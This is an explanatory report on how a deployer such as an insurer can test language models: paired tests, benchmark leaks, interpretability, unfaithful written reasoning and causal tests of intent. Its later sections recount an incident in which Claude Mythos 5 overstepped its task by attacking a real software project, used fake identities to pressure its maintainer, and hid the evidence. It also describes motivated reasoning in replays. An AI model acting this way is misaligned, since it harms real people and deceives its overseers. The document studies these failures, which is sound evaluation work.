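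The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character in a story knows or believes with how well they use that knowledge to answer questions about behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the behaviour questions correctly. On another, the gaps ranged from slightly below zero to 8.5 points. A buyer should not expect a failure rate measured on sonnets or stories to carry over to insurance policies.

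### The same question with unfamiliar content

Defining a concept and using it are different tasks, and one may be harder than the other. A paired test avoids this problem by asking the same question twice, once with familiar content and once with unfamiliar content, while keeping everything needed to work out the answer the same.

The method became well known through Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), who in *GSM-Symbolic* turned GSM8K's school arithmetic problems into templates for generating many versions with different names and numbers. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* summarises their claims: scores varied between versions of the same question, declined when the numbers changed, and dropped by up to 65% when a problem included an irrelevant remark. The post set out to rerun the test on models from 2026, because its author believed that these weaknesses had since gone but had seen no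 published work that showed it. If the new numbers are larger than the old ones, the arithmetic is also harder, so a lower score is weak evidence that a model relied on familiarity with the original questions.

Replacing symbols doesn't change the arithmetic. *A2RBench* (2026) tests models on puzzles whose solution depends only on structure, then tests them again with the symbols swapped, so that a 0 might become an "a". GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar scores on the original puzzles, 41.3% and 39.3%, but after the swap GPT-5 fell to 23.6% and Gemini 3 Pro to 34.8%.

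*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, September 2026) applied the paired test to longer documents. The researchers wrote 12 questions on each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme. Some questions only require finding a statement in the text, while others require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or other inference. The researchers then made ten variants of each document with invented people, places, dates and quantities, which gave 12,000 changed questions to compare with the 1,200 originals.

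Most of the work was keeping the pairs equivalent. If an article mentions fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must still add up. Events must stay in order, and lifespans must stay realistic. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people checked them over about 200 hours. They had to correct almost half of the question-and-answer pairs, which matters to any insurer that plans to have a model write its test.

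All nine models did worse on the invented documents. On reasoning questions whose answer changed with the content, every model dropped by between 6.5 and 8.1 points, and every drop was statistically significant. The largest drop that Tighidet and colleagues report, 15.7 points, comes from one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on inference questions alone. Across all questions, the drops were modest, from 1.3 to 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the nine, fell only from 95.67% to 92.30%, but that means it made about 1.8 times as many errors.

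When models got the changed reasoning questions wrong, they rarely gave the answer to the original question, such as a fact about the real moon programme after reading about an invented one. Tighidet and colleagues checked every wrong answer to the changed questions, and only 1.0% to 3.2% of those on the reasoning questions matched the original answer. Familiarity helps these models in some other way, which the study does not identify. Scores also fell on questions that required only finding a statement, so part of the difficulty may lie in reading unfamiliar material. More reasoning did not remove the gap, which for GPT-OSS-20B was 3.1 points at low effort and about 4.4 at medium and high.

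Scores were often lowest when about half of the names and numbers were invented, and they partly recovered when all of them were. An insurance claim resembles the mixed case because it lists a well-known hospital alongside a patient and charges that are new to the model.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models only repeat familiar word sequences by giving them descriptions of made-up languages in which the right output looks nothing like ordinary text. One task listed letter pairs that are rare in English. When the instructions described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, rare pairs made up a median of 57% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's output. When the instructions included the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English, the figure was 0.2%. Since the list was in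 the prompt both times, the model's behaviour depended on what the instructions meant, which is far from what one would expect of a system that only repeats familiar word sequences. Weaker models did less well, and the paper does not claim human-like understanding for any of the models.

### Leaked questions and faulty ones

A model can also do well because the test was in its training data, since benchmarks circulate on the web and developers train models on web text. The most direct check is to search the training data for the test. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found one, in unrelated passages. They also found that, with one partial exception, simple word-sequence statistics from the same collections did not predict the right answers. Most developers don't publish their training data, so a buyer can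 rarely run such a search. Narayanan and Kapoor could not rule out a leak of the legal and medical questions for that reason.

Outsiders therefore rely mainly on questions the model cannot have seen. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their literary examples from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Templates like those of MemoReason can produce new variants when old ones become public. A changed question can also reveal a leak if the model gives the answer to the original. The insurer can use claims it settled after the training cutoff of Product B's model, provided it has not given them to the seller for a demonstration.

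Low scores can mislead too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts rechecked answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. Benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the cases they audited, and on two benchmarks most of the trouble came from faulty grading. With the errors corrected, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the problems on every benchmark in at least one of four attempts. An insurer that finds Product B failing on one type of claim should have someone read the disputed files before blaming the product.

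### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC puzzles, tried to avoid memorised content altogether with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small handmade games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by playing what the controls do, what the goal is and how the rules change from one level to the next. At least two people without special training have solved each game. The benchmark measures whether the player finishes and how many actions the player needs.

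| Model, 2026 | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (spring) | Standard | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 (spring) | Standard | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (summer) | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's settings | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the spring models noticed the effect of a single action but did not work out the rules of the game from it. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout. Opus 4.7 misunderstood what clicking did in another game. It still cleared the first level in 37 actions, because the mistake happened not to matter there, but got stuck on the second. Someone who read this analysis in the spring could reasonably have concluded that language models cannot form a working theory of an unfamiliar environment.

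That conclusion was wrong within the year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model recorded the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and, with OpenAI's settings, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public. Any report of a language model's failure should therefore give the date and the model's name, and a deployer should repeat the test on the version it is buying before relying on the result. This also applies to the PotARCin results, since GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-5.5.

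It is less clear how far the gains extend beyond such games. Developers knew the format of ARC-AGI-3 by the time they trained Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers targeted training on similar puzzles a plausible factor. Such training would not require a leak of the actual games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it scored lower than the predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Greg Kamradt, a researcher behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one odd game may be an isolated setback and that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. ARC Prize does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

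The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's settings also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense older material when the record grows long. In the standard harness, the score fell from 62.7% at the highest reasoning effort to 17.5% at low effort. With OpenAI's settings, it was at least 98% at both.

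People have disagreed about which figure is fairer since OpenAI published its own result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out any harness built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. Scores from the standard harness are better for comparing models, but a buyer who will run the model with its provider's settings learns more from scores obtained with those settings. Each score applies to a model and harness tested together, so if the seller of Product B changes what the product keeps in memory between steps of a claim, the insurer's old test results no longer describe the product.

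### A paired test of Product B

The insurer can run a small version of MemoReason on its own files. It takes 300 past claims (an invented figure), separate from those in its test of the policy terms, and copies each one, changing the amounts and the names of the patient, doctor and hospital. The items on each bill must still add up to the total, and an amount that was below a policy limit must stay below it. The correct outcome is then the same for both versions, and Product B should reach it both times.

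| | Changed copy right | Changed copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 252 | 30 | 282 |
| Original wrong | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Total | 261 | 39 | 300 |

Product B gets 94% of the originals right and 87% of the changed copies, a drop of 7 points. To find out how much of this could be luck, the insurer gives each pair a value *d*. The value is 1 if only the original was right, −1 if only the changed copy was right, and 0 if both results were the same. The average of *d* is the drop:

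(30 − 9) / 300 = 0.07

The variance of *d* is the average of its squares minus the square of its average. Both 1 and −1 have a square of 1, so the average of the squares is just the share of pairs in which the two results differ:

(30 + 9) / 300 − 0.07² = 0.1300 − 0.0049 = 0.1251

The standard error of the drop is √(0.1251 / 300), or about 0.0204, and the approximate 95% interval is 0.07 ± 1.96 × 0.0204, so the drop is probably between 3 and 11 points. If the changes made no difference, the 39 pairs with differing results should split about evenly, and a split as lopsided as 30 to 9 would come up roughly once in a thousand tests. This calculation takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet, but ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues that many published evaluations lack the statistics to support their conclusions.

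Treating the two sets of results as unrelated samples would give a somewhat wider interval, from about 2 to 12 points. Pairing narrows it because a difficult claim is difficult in both versions, so differences in difficulty between claims largely cancel out. If Product B sometimes treats an identical file differently on two runs, this random inconsistency adds about equally to the 30 and the 9, so on average it doesn't change the gap between them.

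The result means that names or amounts that should not matter are affecting some outcomes, but it does not mean that Product B has memorised old claims. The insurer can look for memorisation by checking whether the explanations in the 30 failed copies mention an amount or a hospital that appears only in the original. It can then make two more sets of copies, one with only the names changed and one with only the amounts changed. If the names cause the failures, replacing them with neutral codes before the file reaches the model may be enough. If the amounts do, ordinary software can do the sums and compare them with the policy limits.

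## Looking inside a model for how it reaches its answers

The insurer can use a paired test to learn that a name or an amount affects some of Product B's decisions, but not how the name leads to a refusal. Researchers who can read a model's internal numbers can sometimes trace the steps in between. This is called mechanistic interpretability, and it is the most direct way to find out whether a correct answer came from a process that tracks the subject. Most of the detailed results are for small or older models.

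### How researchers trace an answer

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer calculates something from a shared list of numbers and adds the result for later layers to use. Much of the calculation happens in units called neurons, which are hard to interpret one at a time because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

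Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in these numbers that each stand for one thing. Queloz and Beckmann describe a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that is active whatever language the text is in. When researchers artificially strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. A circuit is a set of connected parts, often in several layers, that carries out a procedure such as addition.

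*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to map how a model produces an answer. The researchers train a second network, called a replacement model, to imitate the neurons of the original. Only a few of its units, called features, are active at any moment, which makes them easier to label. A person labels a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and noting what they have in common. For a single prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each active feature strengthens or weakens each later feature and the final answer. They delete the weak links and group features with similar meanings to produce a diagram called an attribution graph.

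*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. The replacement model had 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

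The graph alone is only a hypothesis, because it describes the replacement model rather than the original, and because a feature can be active without contributing to the answer. To test whether a feature affects the answer, the researchers lower its value in the original model and see what changes. If the feature is a by-product, the answer should stay the same.

A change in the answer isn't conclusive either, because damage to almost any part of a network can disturb its output. A specific change that the researchers predicted is much stronger evidence. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

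When suppressing part of a model has no effect, the result is harder to interpret. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in which researchers switched off a part that helps the model recall a name from earlier in a sentence. Backup parts in later layers took over, so the model could still give the same answer without a part that normally contributes to it.

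### A diagnosis and a sum

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked it which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that was not named in the prompt.

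The graph showed features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activating features for pre-eclampsia, which then activated features for its other symptoms. The model was therefore not just associating the words in the prompt with the words in the answer. Features for bile system disorders, a competing diagnosis, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's top answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders. This showed that the pre-eclampsia features had helped produce the original question.

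This was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that it does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without experts. In another of their cases, a man had swollen ankles and shortness of breath, and the model sensibly suggested asking about chest pain. They could not tell from the graph for that case whether the model had weighed the two likely diagnoses against each other.

The model added 36 and 59 by a less familiar process that combined two pathways. One estimated the size of the result at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, and a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" led to a result ending in 5. Neither pathway gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92.

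The last-digit feature was also active outside explicit sums, including in tables of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end, and in citations of academic journals. For a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995. It had in effect added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

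### One adder for sums, months and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar kind of reuse in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this instead of counting six places round a ring, even though earlier research had shown that it represents the months in a ring.

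The researchers demonstrated this by copying part of the model's internal state from one question to another. When they copied it from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. When they copied it from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

The model adds by placing numbers on several circles at once. On a circle with period *T*, the number *n* sits at the angle 2π*n*/*T*, so numbers that differ by *T* fall on the same spot. For example, 4, 9, 14 and 19 share a spot on the circle with period 5 but have separate spots on the circle with period 20. The model uses periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The short periods make the result more precise. When the researchers switched off the two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the correct answer.

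In one layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total there, carry out most of this computation for sums, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that three Llama models also use a shared circuit for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and computer code.

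Queloz and Beckmann argue that a general circuit of this kind justifies broader trust than the trace of a single diagnosis, provided that the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit controls the output. The second condition matters for Llama-3.1-8B, which answered only 82% of the month questions correctly even when the interval was at most a year. Most of its errors came when the count ran past December. When Feucht and colleagues copied the model's internal state from month questions it had got wrong into sums, the correct total came out in 63% of trials. So the adder often worked, but the conversion back to a month failed. Feucht and colleagues did not study how that conversion works, and they do not assume that other models add in the same way.

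### Several mechanisms behind one answer

Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied, sometimes cooperating and sometimes competing. Some of these pathways are much more reliable than others, so it is risky to infer from an answer how the model reached it.

A model can reach a right answer through an unsound process. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that researchers trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It did so reliably, but partly by using the names of actors who tended to appear in positive or negative reviews. Replacing an actor's name with one associated with the opposite verdict often reversed the classification.

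A failure also doesn't show that the model lacks a sound process for the task. In another experiment that Queloz and Beckmann cite, language models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. Queloz and Beckmann also discuss a model trained on the turns of Manhattan taxis, which made impossible moves when researchers forced it to take detours. The researchers concluded that it had not learned the street map. But in forthcoming work with a colleague, Queloz and Beckmann recovered an accurate map from the model's internal state and traced the errors to the mechanism that locates the taxi on that map.

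Finding a crude shortcut inside a model is also inconclusive, because the shortcut may be one part of a method that works. In 36 + 59, for example, the rough estimate would be a poor way to add by itself, but it works well combined with the last digit.

Product B got 21 of the insurer's 60 claims about exceptions to exclusions wrong. It may have no usable representation of exceptions, or it may have one that a cruder association between cosmetic surgery and refusal overrides. A model can also fail because it can't write out enough reasoning before it answers, and allowing it more sometimes fixes this. The insurer can test that explanation without access to the model's internals by rerunning the 60 claims at a higher reasoning setting. If the score doesn't improve, a seller may still say that the model has the ability, and could be right, but the insurer needs a product that uses it to answer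 correctly.

### A model's account of its own reasoning

After Claude 3.5 Haiku had added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how. It described adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph for this longer exchange contained the same estimate and last-digit features as before, with no sign of the school method. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add separately, as training adjusts its internal numbers. This training does not require the model's description to match how it adds.

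Reasoning that a model writes out before it answers differs from an explanation it gives afterwards, because the model can use the written steps as working notes. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples of such reasoning. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it calculating the root as its text said. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph suggested that it had guessed.

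In the third example, the user asked for five times that cosine and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model's text presented 0.8 as the calculated value of the cosine, but according to the graph, the model had divided the user's 4 by 5. The researchers then varied the suggested answer. The written reasoning about the cosine consistently ended at the number the user had proposed, while in the square-root problem the model reached the correct result every time. A deployer can run this last check too, since it only requires changing the question.

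Product B writes a short justification for each decision. To measure how often these disclose what caused the decision, the insurer takes 200 claims that Product B paid correctly and adds one sentence to each file, saying that another insurer refused a claim from the same patient last year. The policy gives this no weight. All the figures here are invented. Product B now refuses 26 of the 200. When the insurer reruns the original files unchanged, Product B refuses 4, so random variation probably accounts for about 4 of the 26 refusals and the added sentence for about 22. Only 5 of the 26 justifications mention the other insurer, and the other 21 cite some clause of the policy. Even if all 5 belong to refusals that the sentence caused, the justifications disclose the cause in only about 5 cases out of 22, or 23%, so a claims manager who read only the justifications would miss most of the effect.

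Written reasoning may be less informative in newer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning less useful for detecting what the model is doing. As models work out more without writing it down, the absence of a consideration from the text becomes weaker evidence that the model didn't use it.

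### How far the methods reach

An attribution graph covers one prompt and one answer. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even these graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, so each graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given how the model moves information between words, so it couldn't explain why the model used the user's answer in the cosine example.

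The approximation can also hide intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the type of replacement model that Lindsey and colleagues used. In a toy network whose wiring the researchers knew, the replacement could represent a process of several steps as a sum of single steps while still matching the network's behaviour. This would be a serious error in the pre-eclampsia case, where the question is whether the model took an intermediate step. The suppression experiment on the original model is therefore much better evidence than the graph.

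*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) raises a broader statistical objection. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. They found apparent responses to the people's emotions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made. Méloux and colleagues say that common interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing because their internal numbers are random. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

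Some researchers think the difficulty lies in the replacement models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that people can understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of internal numbers, and that the field misread its early examples of tangled neurons. He calls this a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the hypothesis little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models.

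Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and investigating why models have misbehaved. It also studies models at other levels of detail. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers, without mapping every connection. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Deployers should not plan on receiving a complete explanation of a commercial model soon.

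### What a deployer can ask for

All these experiments require access to a model's weights, the internal numbers set during training. Anyone can download Llama's weights, but the developers of the leading commercial models keep theirs private. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25* describes an exercise in which teams searched for a goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, and the team that could only send prompts and read replies did not find it.

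A deployer in that position can ask the developer for evidence. Queloz and Beckmann say that the system cards many developers publish with new models increasingly include results from studying the model's internals. An insurer could base its requests partly on their definition of understanding, and ask over what range of cases the model meets it.

| Request to the developer | What a useful reply includes |
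|---|---|
| Evidence of a mechanism for the task | The features involved and how the researchers labelled them |
| Evidence that it controls the answer | Predicted and actual changes after suppression, in the version on sale |
| The range of cases | How many prompts the researchers tried, how many gave a clear result, and how closely they resemble insurance claims |
| A control | The same analysis of a network with random weights |
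| A test of written reasoning | How often the reasoning mentions a planted fact that changed the answer |

Few sellers will be able to supply all of this. A seller that rents its model from another company cannot run the suppression experiments itself, and may have only that company's system card to pass on. The card describes the general model without Product B's instructions, tools or policy documents. Both the seller and the insurer can still run the last test in the table.

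## Testing whether a system acted with intent

Product B's written justifications rarely mentioned the planted sentence that changed its decisions, so the insurer cannot rely on them to learn whether the product refuses claims to save money. The insurer can learn more by checking whether the refusals continue when they no longer save money. It must first decide what it means by intent, because people use the word in at least three ways.

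### Prediction, cause and state of mind

Attributing intent to a system is one way to predict its behaviour. The easiest way to guess a chess program's next move is to assume that it wants to win and work out what a player with that aim would do. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that this works without any knowledge of how the program is built. He also held that a system really has beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail. A deployer can find the method useful without agreeing with him. But it cannot distinguish a product that refuses insurance claims to save money from one that refuses complicated claims because it misreads them, if the complicated claims are also the expensive ones.

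Intent can also be a causal property, meaning that a system acts to bring about an outcome. An experiment can test this without settling whether the system has a mind.

Courts and moral critics often look for a state of mind. Criminal law distinguishes killing on purpose from killing through carelessness, and what the person knew often matters too. Replaying a system's decisions will not settle whether it has such mental states. The insurer can act without an answer, since a company may be liable for what its software does even if nobody proves the software intended it.

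### If the outcome had been secured anyway

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, gave the causal sense a mathematical form. Suppose that an agent chose action *a*, and let *O* be something the action affects, such as whether a department reaches its savings target. Write EU(*a*) for the value the agent expects from *a*, averaged over the situations it considers possible. Write EU(*a*′; *O* as under *a*) for the value it would expect from a different action *a*′ if *O* were guaranteed to turn out as it would have under *a*. In the simplest case, the agent did *a* in order to affect *O* if two conditions hold:

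EU(*a*) > EU(*a*′) for every alternative *a*′

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′; *O* as under *a*) for at least one alternative *a*′

In words, the agent preferred *a*, but would have rated some other action at least as highly if *O* had been guaranteed anyway. The full definition allows several outcomes to matter together and uses the smallest set that satisfies the second condition. To have intended a particular result, the agent must also have thought it possible and considered no other possible result better.

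As an invented example, suppose Product B chooses as if reaching the savings target were worth 5 and refusing a borderline claim were worth −2, and that one such claim decides whether the department reaches the target. Refusing it is worth 5 − 2 = 3 and paying it is worth 0, so Product B refuses. If the department were certain to reach the target anyway, paying would be worth 5 and refusing would still be worth 3, so Product B would pay. Product B therefore refused in order to reach the target. The refusal also distresses the patient, but if the patient were going to be distressed either way, paying would still be worth 0 and Product B would still refuse. The distress was therefore a side effect, even if Product B predicted it.

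*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a policy π, a rule for what the agent does in each situation. The second condition becomes EU(π) ≤ EU(π′; *O* as under π). The paper also lets the guarantee apply in only some situations, since an agent may aim at an outcome in one situation and produce it by accident in another.

Testers can't directly observe how Product B values different outcomes, and it may not have stable values. Ward and colleagues show how to infer intentions from behaviour instead, including the behaviour of language models. The tester tells the system that the outcome it is suspected of intending is already guaranteed, then checks whether its choice changes. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so one changed choice is weak evidence, and the tester has to compare rates over many runs.

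### Product B and the savings target

To run such a test, the insurer saves Product B's full input from just before a decision and makes two versions of it that differ in one fact. That fact should affect whether the action still serves the suspected aim, and nothing else that bears on the decision. The insurer decides beforehand what to count, then runs both versions many times and compares the results.

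In an invented test, the insurer takes 200 borderline claims that its assessors could reasonably pay or refuse, and splits them at random into two groups of 100. For one group, the instructions mention that the department has not yet reached its savings target for the month. For the other, they mention that it has. Product B refuses 38 of the 100 claims when the target is unmet and 21 of the 100 when the department has met it, a difference of 17 percentage points. Its standard error is

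√(0.38 × 0.62 / 100 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 100) ≈ 0.063

so the approximate 95% interval is 0.17 ± 1.96 × 0.063, or about 5 to 29 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. To measure it to within 5 points either way, the insurer would need about 620 claims in each group. Running each claim under both versions would probably take fewer, for the same reason that pairing helped in the test with changed names and amounts.

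The result is good evidence that the news about the target changes some decisions. The policy gives the target no role in deciding a claim, so the insurer should remove the line about it from the instructions, whatever the insurer concludes about intent.

The result does not establish that Product B refuses claims to save money. Mentioning an unmet target may simply make strict decisions more likely, just as a gloomy opening makes a gloomy story more likely. The insurer can check this with a third version that keeps the unmet target but adds that another company will pay these claims and that refusing them does not count towards the target. If refusals fall to about 21 in 100, they depended on what a refusal would achieve, whereas if they stay near 38, mentioning the target was enough to raise them.

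The insurer also cannot tell which refusals the target caused, because about 21 of the 38 would probably have happened anyway and nothing distinguishes them from the other 17. Equal rates would have been ambiguous too, because Product B might have had no such aim or might have ignored the line about the target.

### What Claude Mythos 5 did

Investigators used replays of this kind after an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on an exercise that required an agent to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

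In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

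The institute ran the test under unusual conditions. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the model did not break out of anything. Some instructions also mistakenly barred the model from the network needed for the solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with this mistake. But the mistake cannot explain all the unsanctioned actions, because UK AISI also found some in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

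Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, and the institute concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, such a by-product can still be intentional. If Mythos 5 would not have created the fake identities when the maintainer's approval was already certain, then it created them to get that approval. It was much less clear whether the model believed the maintainer was a real person. In August, the institute could not say to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

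### Replaying the incident with different facts

During the exercise, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas". If it attacked because it thought they were simulated, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

When the record of a long task becomes too long for a model to take in, the harness has the model summarize it and continue from the summary. The researchers took such a summary from just before a key step in the attack and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then made up to 16 further edits indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider, such as a note that the attack would have real-world consequences. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access supplied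 the results of its actions. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no edits to 16.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would harm real people and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack or prepared a further one in every run. With an added section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The explicit instruction therefore greatly reduced attacks, while the facts about who would be harmed had no visible effect on them.

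An honest mistake about the maintainer is therefore unlikely to explain the attack. It is harder to say what Mythos 5 knew while attacking. It gave its answers in separate runs, and a model may reach a correct conclusion when questioned without using it during a task. Its answers are thus weaker evidence of knowledge than those of a person who says that an act will hurt someone and then does it. Across the models in the replays, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm.

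The replays are a less direct test of whether Mythos 5 attacked in order to complete its task. One edit stated that the attack would not lead to the protected data, which should have removed the reason for attacking, but the model continued. Taken alone, this counts against the idea that it was pursuing the data. However, the model seems to have disregarded the edit, because the longer the attack went on, the more often its output described attacking as helpful to the task. A replay in which the agent already has the data would match the formal definition more closely, but none of the 16 edits created that situation.

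Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments Mythos 5 gave that the maintainer was simulated. It often pointed to a file in the project written for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files in their projects. In some answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment, although it was released in June 2026. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation for these errors.

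They call this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tends to reach conclusions that would make it acceptable to continue. They suspect that training which favours completing tasks is responsible, but describe their evidence as relatively indirect. The one-sidedness of the errors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and arguments for that conclusion were therefore less likely to seem invalid. The change over time is more persuasive. As the attack continued, Mythos 5 stated more often that the maintainer was simulated. But another model reviewed the results of Mythos 5's actions in 25 runs and judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only 1.

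### Why newer models attacked less

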